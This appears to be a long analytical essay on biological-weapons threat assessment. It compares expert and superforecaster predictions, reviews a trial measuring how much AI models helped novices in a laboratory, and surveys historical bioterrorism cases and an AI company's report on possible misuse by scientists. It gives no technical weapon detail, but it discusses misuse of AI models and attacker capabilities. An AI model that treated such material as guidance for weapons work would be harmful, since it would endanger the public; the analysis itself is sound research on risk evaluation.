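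Writing down a threat model so that others can criticise it could also help adversaries learn what it assumes. The National Research Council committee wanted the Department of Homeland Security to document its model fully enough for outside scientists to review it. The committee also listed terrorists among the parties with an interest in the assessment, "who would like to discover U.S. assessments and policies".

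## Whether an evaluator's profession changes the judgment

People with other training might have judged Iraq or the influenza papers differently, but nobody at the time asked two professions the same question and compared the answers. Researchers have made that comparison in several surveys about biological attack. In one case researchers also measured the right answer, so we can see which group came closest and what kind of mistake each made.

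### Surveys about the chance of an attack

In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) surveyed 59 American experts, in fields from biological science and veterinary medicine to counterterrorism, about the threat of biological weapons. The US government had suspended funding for some influenza research until it could weigh the risks and benefits, and they pointed out that it would first have to judge how likely biological weapons were to threaten the country. Such assessments often rely on expert opinion because past attacks are few and intelligence is limited (Boddie, 2015, *Assessing the Biological Threat*). The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for senior or confident members to sway the rest.

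After two rounds the experts still disagreed widely. Trained biologists often rated the use of a biological weapon as less likely than the other experts did, and answers also differed with age. The panel thought that use by a state was significantly less likely than use by terrorists or other non-state actors. It rated religious extremists the most likely attackers, though not significantly more likely than violent political groups or disgruntled individuals.

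The biologists may have given lower ratings because they knew more about how hard such weapons are to make, or because they found it hard to imagine people like their colleagues wanting one. They also had an incentive to give low estimates, since high ones would have strengthened the case for restricting research. Biodefence specialists had the opposite incentive. A rating of how likely use is combines the chance that somebody tries with the chance that the attempt works, so we can't tell from it which of the two a respondent doubted. With a panel of 59, it is also hard to separate the effect of profession from that of age.

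In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to human survival. The 169 participants included 14 experts on biological risk and 89 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. At the end, the median biological-risk expert put the chance that disease would drive humanity to extinction by 2100 at 1.01 per cent, more than eighty times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.012 per cent.

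However, that gap is poor evidence about biologists. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, says the organisers recruited some experts through groups concerned with existential risk, and that these experts were probably more worried than biosecurity experts in general. Eight of the fourteen experts were graduate students, the most common speciality was health security, and only seven completed the final survey. On narrower questions about laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, the experts and the superforecasters gave fairly similar answers. The experts also expected fewer international health emergencies than the superforecasters.

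Williams suggests that one or both groups may have failed to connect their overall estimate with their estimates for particular events, or that the experts had in mind a danger the narrower questions left out. The procedure may also have contributed. Participants could discuss the narrower questions and revise their answers over several months. But the organisers asked about extinction, where the gap was widest, only in separate surveys without written reasons, because they feared that debating it might generate dangerous ideas.

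The teams' written arguments covered motive as well as ability. Many forecasters doubted that biological weapons had much strategic value, and one wrote of states, "I'm struggling to see the incentive". Others answered that a country without nuclear weapons might want a deterrent, or that someone who wanted to kill everyone would not mind an indiscriminate weapon. They also disagreed about which past events to count. Most counted only attacks that had caused the amount of harm in question, which gave a frequency of zero for nearly every type of attack. The exception was smaller attacks by states, since Japan had used biological weapons against China during the Second World War. That history fits poorly with the American panel's belief that states were the less likely users, though the panel was judging only the coming decade.

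*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate future biological risk, treating them as the gold standard while accepting that they may be wrong. Anyone who wants a single number from them still has to decide which group to believe. Williams thinks the choice is unclear because superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-term questions.

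*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a later study published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, found no such divide. In it, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Of the experts, 78 per cent had doctorates, and 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a leading team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters' estimates were similar. Both groups misjudged the timing, since most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

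Another scenario in the study suggests how much these estimates depend on motive. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30,000 people can do this today and that AI gave the ability to 50 million more. The number of capable people would rise more than a thousandfold, but the experts' estimate rose only about fourfold. They may have thought that very few of the newly capable people would want to cause an epidemic, or that much of the existing risk comes from laboratory accidents.

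It is also odd that this scenario worried the experts no more than a high score on a written test, since the score is at best a sign that such ability may follow. A model that scores that well might also help skilled attackers, which could justify the higher figure. Otherwise, the experts were treating a test result as if it were uplift.

### A forecast that researchers could check

None of these surveys can show who was right about the risk of an epidemic, but the Active Site trial answers the narrower question of what beginners can do in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 novices, meaning adults with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. In the summer of 2025, they worked alone for four hours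 a day over eight weeks on basic molecular-biology tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. They had low-risk materials and no laboratory training except in safety. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did (6.6 per cent), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2 per cent). A difference that small could easily arise by chance. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

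The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through nearly every procedure. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give people like these a very large advantage in the time they had, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

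One of the trial's senior authors, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), values the trial partly because it established how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* shows this disagreement in forecasts that Parry, Williams and colleagues collected before the results were known. They asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks. The table gives their median answers and the figures the trial's planners had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

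| Source of the figures | Internet only | Internet and AI | Implied gain from AI | AI figure ÷ internet figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, mostly because they overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI. They expected more than four times as many to succeed with the internet alone as actually did, an error of 23 percentage points, while the superforecasters were off by less than two. The two groups expected AI to add similar amounts, 10 points for the virologists and 8 for the superforecasters, and their errors on this were also similar.

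The virologists expected AI to raise novices' success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. But the virologists forecast that a larger share of novices would succeed with AI. An AI company that asked both groups for a forecast would therefore have found the superforecasters' answer more alarming if it asked only about the relative increase, and the virologists' if it asked what share would succeed.

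These gains are rough estimates, because a group's median forecaster on one question may not be its median forecaster on the other. The virologists and biosecurity experts combined had median forecasts of 20 and 40 per cent, a gap of 20 points, twice the gap for the virologists alone. Biosecurity experts may therefore have expected more from AI than either of the other groups, even though their forecasts of the success rates fell between the other two. If so, backgrounds in biosecurity and virology lead to different mistakes, and "expert" is too broad a label for both.

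The groups were also small. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and obtained p-values of 0.179 for the internet-only forecast and 0.065 for the forecast with AI. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-values for superforecasters compared with all the experts were even higher, at 0.727 and 0.239. These tests compare averages, which a few extreme answers can shift, so they may miss a difference between typical members.

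Parry and colleagues also resampled the answers many times. In more than 75 per cent of the samples, the superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts, the virologists gave the highest, and the biosecurity experts were in between. They call this ordering robust, which is a generous description if up to a quarter of the samples produced a different one.

One more comparison supports a real difference between professions. Parry and colleagues ranked all 77 people by their accuracy on 12 questions about the trial, and the top fifteen were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to profession, the chance of finding no virologists in the top fifteen would be about 1.5 per cent. But Parry and colleagues admit that the choice of fifteen was arbitrary. The scoring also rewarded people who could express their uncertainty as a range of the right width, which superforecasters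 have practised. Some of the virologists may have known as much about novices as the top fifteen did but been worse at turning that knowledge into numbers.

The planners were also too optimistic. Hong and colleagues had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but they still assumed that nearly three times as many people would succeed with the internet alone as actually did. They also expected a larger gain from AI than the virologists or superforecasters did. However, they expected one core task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, and 55 per cent of the internet-only group completed it. Experts can therefore overestimate the difficulty of a particular task even when they underestimate the difficulty overall.

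People without expertise also overrated AI. Participants without AI, who had no way to learn its limits, grew more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it less helpful than they had at first. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, possibly because some skills are easier to pick up by watching than by reading.

### How knowledge distorts predictions about beginners

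The virologists' error looks like the curse of expertise. The name comes from experiments Pamela Hinds published in 1999, in which people predicted how long beginners would need to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail. *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product* (Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein, 2011) reports that experts made larger errors than people of intermediate skill, and that Hinds attributed this to the experts' failure to recall their own difficult start.

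Popular summaries conflict on whether the experts' estimates were too low or too high. The training company OpenSesame reports that the experts underestimated the time beginners would take. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2021), summarising another blog's account of what seems to be the same experiment, reports that experienced salespeople guessed about twice as long as beginners needed. Only the first version is consistent with Hinds's explanation, because someone who had forgotten an early struggle would expect other people to learn quickly.

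The effect can occur without long experience. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, gave students a puzzle and asked others to predict how long the solvers would take. Some predictors, chosen at random, also received the solution. The solvers took 422 seconds on average, counting those who gave up at the ten-minute limit. Predictors who did not know the answer guessed 281 seconds, and those who did guessed 216. Both groups were too optimistic, and knowing the answer accounted for about a third of the informed group's error. Similarly, even the best group of forecasters predicting the laboratory trial was too optimistic about novices who had AI.

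Loewenstein and colleagues then let another 53 students tie their own pay to the accuracy of one predictor, and 33 picked someone who knew the solution. The students expected informed predictors to earn more, although those predictors actually earned less. The preference was not quite strong enough to rule out chance, but in a second experiment almost a third of participants paid for an answer that made their predictions worse. An organisation that wants to know what beginners can do in a virology laboratory would probably make the same choice and ask a virologist.

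Asking experts to set their own knowledge aside may not work. In the first of four experiments in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022), 131 students answered forty trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what percentage of other students would know each answer without studying. They went through the whole set three times. As they learned the answers, they increasingly overestimated how many questions other people could answer and became worse at telling the hard questions from the easy ones.

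As the students in Tullis and Feder's study learned, they lost a useful clue about which questions others would find hard. Someone who struggles with a question has a reason to think that others will struggle too, but someone who has learned every answer finds all the questions easy and can no longer tell which are hard. A common explanation for the bias is that people rely too heavily on their own experience, but Tullis and Feder found that students relied on it less as they learned, and that making people rely on it less did not improve their estimates. They also cite earlier studies in which warnings about the bias, instructions to consider the other person's point of view and financial rewards for accuracy all failed to remove it.

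This account fits the trial better than the idea that experts think everything is easy. The planners overestimated the overall success rate and misjudged the difficulty of one task, the same two kinds of error that Tullis and Feder's students made. The account also suggests that virologists need information about beginners more than they need modesty. In a third experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, people who learned how others had performed became less prone to the error.

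Virologists may also misjudge beginners because the ones they know are students with supervisors, colleagues and a protocol that already works in their laboratory. The trial's participants had none of these. A virologist who pictured a typical first-year student could have remembered how hard the work once was and still guessed 30 per cent. Parry and colleagues' data cannot distinguish forgetting from picturing the wrong beginner. Either mistake would weaken a bench scientist's testimony that newcomers learn fast, which is a disputed point in the debate over tacit knowledge.

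Inexperienced evaluators can misjudge beginners too. Billeter and colleagues asked 48 people to predict how many times they could trace a star while seeing it only in a mirror. The participants were overconfident before trying, became too pessimistic after two minutes of practice, and kept underestimating their progress for several rounds. An evaluator who had failed at a laboratory task for an afternoon might likewise conclude that no beginner could learn it. The most accurate judges of novices may be people who struggled and then improved recently enough to remember both, which would explain why people with intermediate skill did better than experts in Hinds's experiments.

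All these experiments used phones, puzzles, trivia or tracing. They show that knowledge can distort predictions about beginners, but not how large the distortion is when a biologist judges laboratory work.

### How much wrong advice explains

Some of the novices failed because of what the models told them, whereas the curse of expertise concerns what people can do. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published a reanalysis of the trial, based on the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on a planning step that participants could complete entirely on a computer, by choosing the right materials from a list. It seemed the sort of problem where a model should help most.

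In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials appeared to have asked for the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task. That looked like strong evidence that hands-on skill was the obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several things, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Measured against those 29 people rather than the 56, the success rate rises from 21 to 41 per cent.

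The higher figure is an upper estimate of how well the group could have done with good advice, because the 29 people who got the planning right may have been more capable or more careful than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the others would have failed later anyway. Still, the original coding had led readers to blame poor manual skill for failures that began with a wrong choice made at a computer.

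Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and that they cope much better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore find more uplift. Forecasters who answered a follow-up survey after seeing the 2025 result gave a median prediction that only 7 per cent of an AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030. Those figures may be too low, since many experts in the institute's earlier study expected AI to match a team of virologists years later than it did. Experts have so far underestimated how soon models would gain new abilities, while overestimating what beginners can do with them. Underestimating the models may matter more as they improve.

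Better advice might have brought the AI group's results closer to what the virologists predicted, but bad advice cannot explain the virologists' largest mistake. They also expected 30 per cent of the internet-only group to succeed, and that group received no advice from a chatbot.

### Whether anyone will try and whether they could succeed

The surveys suggest that a background in biology affects the two judgments in opposite ways. In 2015, trained biologists tended to think the use of a biological weapon less likely than their colleagues in security did. Ten years later, virologists thought it much more likely than superforecasters did that untrained people could do laboratory work. Biologists could sincerely hold both views if they believe that many people could make such a weapon but hardly anyone wants to.

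Mirror-imaging would produce the same pair of answers. A biologist who projected her own goals onto strangers would expect few of them to attempt an attack, and if she projected her own skill, she would expect many to be capable of one. The errors would partly cancel in an overall estimate of risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a virologist thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a serious attempt in the next decade and a 30 per cent chance that it would succeed, while a political scientist puts these chances at 25 per cent and 8 per cent. Their overall estimates are 1.5 per cent and 2 per cent, so they seem to agree.

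If both then read about a trial and decided that the chance of success was 6.6 per cent, the virologist's overall estimate would fall to about 0.3 per cent and the political scientist's to about 1.7 per cent. The trial would settle their disagreement about skill but reveal that their estimates of motive already differed fivefold.

Parry and colleagues' follow-up survey gives some idea of how much such evidence changes estimates of risk. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Before the result, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a two-hundredfold difference, and people whose predictions about novices proved accurate had given only slightly lower figures than everyone else. Most of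 the disagreement about risk must therefore have come from something other than differing views of beginners' laboratory skill. The range narrowed in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had also seen one another's answers.

Different beliefs about motive are an obvious possible explanation, but the survey cannot confirm it because its outbreak question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. An expert could give a high figure while believing that nobody would use such a weapon on purpose. To find out how profession affects each judgment, researchers would have to ask the same biologists, security specialists and generalists separately how many people would attempt an attack and how many of those would succeed.

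The evidence for a causal effect is also stronger in the puzzle experiment than in the biologists' ratings. Loewenstein and colleagues gave the puzzle's solution to people chosen at random, so the knowledge itself must have caused their worse predictions, and something similar may well happen to virologists. People aren't randomly assigned to become biologists, so the biologists' lower ratings in 2015 could reflect their training, age, interest in keeping research free of restrictions, or the kind of person who enters the field. The biologists may also have been right, although a decade without a large-scale biological attack is only weak evidence for a low estimate.

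## Whether known attackers resemble the imagined ones

Police, courts and scholars have documented people who tried to use biological agents. Evaluators can use these accounts to check whether real attackers resemble the ones that AI companies, sociologists of science and terrorism scholars imagine.

### How many of the cases were real

Most of the cases in the historical record never involved a biological agent. Carus (1998) examined 269 allegations from the twentieth century in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a survey he later extended to the end of 2000, and found good evidence for 180 cases that did not involve a government. He counts people with a political, religious or other ideological cause as terrorists, and those who wanted something like money or revenge as criminals.

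| What the perpetrators did | Terrorists | Criminals | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a threat or staged a hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |
| Showed interest only | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Acquired an agent | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Acquired and used an agent | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| All confirmed cases | 27 | 56 | 97 | 180 |

Three-quarters of the confirmed cases were threats or hoaxes, and the hoaxers seem to have been different people from the attackers. Carus found almost no overlap between people who had a biological agent and people who announced that they had one. A total that includes hoaxes is therefore better evidence of what frightens the public than of who might make a weapon.

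Carus could confirm only five terrorist groups that used or tried to use a biological agent over a hundred years. Only one, the Rajneesh religious group in Oregon, demonstrably made anyone ill. A Polish official claimed that resistance fighters had killed 200 Germans with biological agents during the Second World War, but nobody has confirmed it.

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, has collected more recent cases, though it also counts chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced a START database of 517 events from 1990 to 2017. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a later START collection of 593 events up to 2024, nearly all with an ideological motive or a suspected one. About 130 involved a biological agent, and 28 of those, roughly a fifth, reached an attack or an attempted attack, compared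 with about half of the chemical events. Biological work may be harder, or the police may interrupt it sooner. In 51 events the plotters considered both kinds of weapon, so some of the biological plots that stopped may have continued as chemical ones.

The harm has also been limited. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in START's collection has used a toxin, a poison that is made by a living thing and does not spread from person to person as an infection can. All the CBRN attacks in the collection together caused 546 known deaths in 35 years, far fewer than the millions that Amodei fears.

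Even the number of incidents depends on the definition. Carus confirmed 40 criminal cases in the 1990s alone, whereas *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a count of 24 "biocrimes" between 1990 and 2015, with one death. The paper gives estimates ranging from 0.35 to 3.5 biological crimes and terrorist incidents a year. An evaluator who wants to know how many people choose biology therefore starts with tenfold uncertainty about how many already have.

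### Lone attackers and groups

For 65 of his cases, Carus could estimate how many people were involved. One person acted alone in 43, two to four people took part in 19, and three involved larger groups. Nineteen of the lone perpetrators acquired an agent and 12 used it. Hymans called the lone terrorist with a weapon of mass destruction a Hollywood fantasy, and he is right that none of these perpetrators made such a weapon, but individuals have often managed something smaller.

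None of those 43 people was a terrorist by Carus's definition. Thirty-seven were criminals, and he could not classify the other six. START's records show a similar pattern. In its collection of mainly ideological events, formal groups account for 64 per cent and individuals for 14 per cent. A separate START database covers 541 people who pursued or used CBRN weapons, including ordinary criminals. Of these, 184 acted alone, and 136 of those 184 had criminal motives.

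The malicious but average individual in the AI companies' threat model therefore combines features that have usually belonged to different people. He works alone, as the criminals did, and wants mass death, as a few of the groups did. Such people exist, including the Norwegian ultranationalist whom Brent and McKelvey cite, but he made explosives. START's database includes 11 Islamists and 12 right-wing extremists who acted alone, though Binder does not report how many of them were interested in biology.

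Carus also found that a small group usually had one member with scientific skill, while the others directed or supported the work. In murders in Russia in 1910 and India in 1933, the man who wanted a relative dead lacked the skill and found a doctor willing to help. These cases support part of the AI companies' argument, because a person asked to help with a murder may refuse or call the police, while an AI model without safeguards might do neither. But both doctors did practical work themselves, which advice from a model cannot replace.

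### How much training they had

The record supports the AI companies' view most strongly on skill. Carus could judge expertise in only 59 cases. In 23, at least one perpetrator had scientific or medical training, and 16 of those involved a physician or a microbiologist with a doctorate. He found no sign of expertise in the other 36. At most six of those 36 led to anyone acquiring an agent, and only one person, a prison inmate who murdered a guard, used one.

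Untrained people have thus taken an interest in biological agents, mostly without success, as one would expect if skill were the main barrier. But some of them were not trying to make a weapon. Eight of the 36 cases were extortion plots, in which a believable threat might have been enough. Carus found only one extortionist who had a biological agent, and that man had a doctorate in microbiology.

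START could establish the education of only 148 of the 541 people in its database. Of those 148, 105 had at least some university education, including 54 with some postgraduate education. Their most common field was medicine, including pharmacology. The share of everyone in the database with some university education could be anywhere from 19 per cent, if none of the other 393 people went to university, to 92 per cent, if all of them did. News reports are a major source for the database, and they are probably more likely to mention that a suspect is a doctor than that he left school at eighteen, so the 148 may be better educated than the rest.

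Binder concludes that most ideologically motivated perpetrators, including those who carried out attacks, have little technical ability or experience. He also finds that sophisticated biological work is extremely rare and limited to crimes involving insiders. Twelve individuals in the database each killed five or more people, for a total of 203 deaths. All twelve had criminal motives, and START could confirm an advanced education for only one. This shows that people without much education can kill with CBRN weapons, but it is poor evidence about biological weapons in particular because Binder does not report deaths from biological weapons separately.

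Research on violent extremists in general complicates the picture of the attacker as uneducated. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineers were heavily over-represented among violent Islamists. They did not think recruiters' need for bomb-makers could explain this, and gave more weight to thwarted careers and a temperament that values order and certainty.

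Engineering graduates have the basic technical background that Anthropic's known-weapons threshold describes, though they may never have worked in a biology laboratory. If AI can supply enough biology to people trained in other fields, the engineers in Gambetta and Hertog's study are a better example of whom to worry about than people with no education. There would still be very few of them, because hardly any engineers become violent extremists, even though engineers are common among the extremists.

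### What they wanted and whether they kept going

Few known perpetrators wanted mass death. The most common aim Carus could identify was to terrorise people (37 cases), followed by murder (21) and extortion (16). He lists mass murder as an aim in at most four cases. Dark Harvest, a British protest group, wanted only to draw attention to an island the military had contaminated. Mitsuru Suzuki, a Japanese physician arrested in 1966, had infected at least 66 people, apparently because he resented how his superiors had treated him during his training.

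Attackers who cause high casualties do not always intend to. In many of the 71 purely criminal CBRN cases that START has collected so far, the perpetrator harmed members of the public to punish an employer or hurt a business rival. Some of the largest numbers of injuries occurred because the perpetrator did not know or did not care what would happen.

However, some people do want to kill on an enormous scale. In the early 1970s, Steven Pera and Allan Schwander formed R.I.S.E., an American group that planned to kill most of the human race so that it could start again. According to Carus, the group was on the verge of acting when the Chicago police arrested its leaders. Its aim closely matches that of the attacker pessimists imagine.

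Experts have done less well at predicting which groups would take this path. In a 1989 RAND study, Jeffrey Simon suggested looking for groups with a history of high-casualty attacks and some sophistication in weapons or tactics. In 1996 a draft report for the North Atlantic Assembly, a body of legislators from NATO countries, used similar criteria and gave examples that included the Japanese Red Army, neo-Nazis and Hezbollah. Carus objected that some groups on the Assembly's list had never, as far as anyone knew, considered biological agents. The Rajneesh group had no history of high-casualty attacks, so an analyst using either set of criteria could easily have missed it. Both sets described dangerous terrorist groups in general, and the analysts may have assumed that the most dangerous groups would want the most dangerous weapons.

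START's records of failed plots are the best evidence about whether attackers persist. Of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned, at least 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons. One British couple planned an attack with a toxin and then switched to a bomb. An Islamic State cell in Sydney gave up a chemical plot in 2017, tried to bomb an aircraft, and returned to the chemical plot before the authorities stopped it.

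These people kept their aim but changed weapons, much as terrorism scholars would expect. They poorly match a threat model in which the attacker has chosen biology and keeps working at it. A safeguard that stops a biological plot might therefore lead the attacker to switch to another weapon, which would usually be less catastrophic but could still kill people. Binder suspects that other conventional attackers also considered CBRN weapons and dropped the idea without anyone finding out, though he has no evidence of how many.

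### Four cases

Koblentz observed that experts from every school of thought argue from the same few cases. Four of these cases show how much actors interested in biological weapons can differ.

| Case | Motive | Organisation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneesh group, Oregon, 1984 | To keep local people from voting | Religious commune, with a nurse in charge of the work | About 751 people ill, none killed |
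| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, 1990–93 | To kill large numbers of people and take control of Japan | Rich cult with trained scientists | No known illness from its biological work |
| Al-Qaeda, Afghanistan, 1997–2001 | To acquire a weapon that its enemies said they feared | International terrorist organisation | No weapon; allied forces ended the project |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Never tested in court | One government scientist, according to the Justice Department | 22 people ill, of whom 5 died |

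The most ambitious groups achieved the least with biological agents. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both had money, members and a willingness to kill, but as far as investigators know, neither made anyone ill with a biological agent. The Rajneesh group wanted to make people too ill to vote in a local election. It made hundreds ill, but its plan to influence the election failed.

*The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) treats the Oregon case as a warning about small, highly motivated organisations with limited resources. The group's modest aim is just as important. The group considered causing a more serious disease but decided against it because a severe outbreak would attract too much attention. An evaluator who assumed that every attacker wants as many deaths as possible would have predicted that the group would choose the more serious disease. The nurse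 in charge relied on a trained laboratory technician, so the case does not show that untrained people can succeed.

Sociologists of science would have predicted Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons. The cult had money and had recruited skilled scientists, including some trained in microbiology, but these were not enough. It remained interested in mass killing after that failure and later attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent.

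Al-Qaeda's effort had a similar result to Aum's but is a weaker test of what a determined group can do. Leitenberg calls the work extremely incompetent, but says it had barely begun when allied forces raided the site in December 2001, so nobody knows what the group would have achieved with another five years. By 2009 he had found no sign that the work had resumed, which suggests limited persistence, although al-Qaeda was also under constant military pressure by then. He also says that reports of related groups producing a toxin in Britain, France and Iraq were all false.

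Of the four biological efforts, only the anthrax letters killed anyone, and their sender's identity is less certain than the other attackers'. The FBI was preparing charges against Bruce Ivins when he died by suicide in July 2008, according to CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011). The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) records that the Justice Department closed the case on 19 February 2010 after concluding that he had acted alone. No court examined the evidence against him or the account of his motive.

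The FBI had asked the Council to review the bureau's scientific work. The review committee found genetic similarities between the anthrax in the letters and material in a flask at the army institute where Ivins worked, which was consistent with the FBI's conclusion that the flask was the original source. But investigators had not fully explored other explanations. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish the anthrax's origin. The committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty, and it saw no classified material.

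These reservations weaken one step in the case against Ivins but don't implicate anyone else. Leitenberg, writing before the review came out, thought the sender was almost certainly a fully trained American scientist with access to good facilities. If he was right, the letters are the leading example of an attacker whom the novice thresholds do not describe. But using the case to show what a lone insider can do means relying on investigators' claim that Ivins acted alone, which was never tested at trial.

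### The scientists in Anthropic's report

None of the older cases involved a capable AI model, which makes Anthropic's September 2026 report disclosing five cases of possible biological misuse unusually valuable. Anthropic says it knows of no other company that has published evidence of this kind. All five cases involved working scientists whose projects concerned viruses or toxins and could have served medicine as well as weapons. Anthropic wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm," and withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger.

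The cases in the report are concerning but fall well short of proving intent. In one, apparently civilian researchers sought a grant for virus work at a military research institute. In another, a scientist on a state research programme told the model to keep descriptions in progress reports vague. In a third, a scientist's project had the explicit goal of developing painkillers and other drugs, but its results could also have helped someone design harmful substances.

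Anthropic also treats the users' efforts to hide who they were as a warning sign. Analysts of Iraq made a similar inference from the obstruction of inspectors. But the scientists worked in places where Anthropic does not offer its models, so they had to conceal something to use them for any purpose. Concealment would be stronger evidence if Anthropic could show that scientists in the same places who were doing harmless work concealed less.

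The individual scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic points to the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If something similar were happening here, the harmful aim would belong to an institution, and a scientist's conversation with a model might not reveal it. A threat model based only on the user's motive would miss this possibility.

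The Washington Examiner was less careful in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, which reported that the case studies showed researchers using the models to develop such weapons. Anthropic had written that the models were being used in ways that could support weapons development. The newspaper attributed to the researchers an intention that Anthropic had expressly declined to assert.

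The cases are better evidence about skill. These users were trained, had institutional backing, and wanted help with research they already understood. One was a scientist planning risky influenza research, and Anthropic judged that the model gave him or her limited help, mostly with clerical work and planning the study. Another user produced a complete grant application in about an hour. None of them was a novice, the kind of user Anthropic mostly had in mind when it designed the safeguards on its older models.

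The five cases in Anthropic's report are not evidence that novices aren't trying, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and says they are not typical misuse. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. That kind of search finds scientists who work for states, but it cannot show how many amateurs asked for help elsewhere. Anthropic does think openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users. A published count of such requests, including those the models refused, would test Amodei's fear more directly than these five cases.

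### How the gaps could mislead an evaluator

Known attackers came to notice because they acted, boasted or got caught, so they may differ from those who remain unknown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 untrained and 20 trained people secretly begin work on a biological weapon. If the untrained people ask openly for help, investigators might notice 50% of them but only 10% of the trained people, and would then know of 40 untrained people and two trained ones. But if most of the untrained people give up before anyone notices, investigators might find 5% of them and 60% of the trained people, or four untrained people and 12 trained ones. The typical attacker could therefore appear to be untrained or trained, depending on which of the same hundred people investigators notice.

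The Oregon case shows that even a successful attack can go unrecognised. The authorities uncovered the Rajneesh group's biological programme only when the group collapsed. If its members had stayed loyal, the one terrorist attack in Carus's survey that made people ill might still be recorded as a natural outbreak of food poisoning. Other small attacks may have been mistaken for natural outbreaks too. A very large outbreak would be harder to overlook, but investigators might still fail to establish that it was deliberate.

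The record is also geographically uneven. More than a third of the people in START's database with a known location operated in the United States. Binder thinks this is probably because American courts publish more than courts elsewhere, and that it doesn't show Americans are especially drawn to these weapons. START also relied entirely on public sources and did not interview perpetrators. This limits what it can say about motive, since newspaper reports of an arrest rarely include the person's reasons for choosing a weapon.

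Carus saw rapid growth in the 1990s, when 153 of his 180 confirmed cases occurred, and thought that deadlier attacks were becoming more likely. But START's figures for ideologically motivated CBRN events have generally fallen since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. This decline counts against a simple expectation that attempts will increase as biotechnology spreads. It can't show the effect of today's AI, because START stopped collecting events in June 2024, before the release of any of the models that led companies to adopt their strongest biological safeguards.

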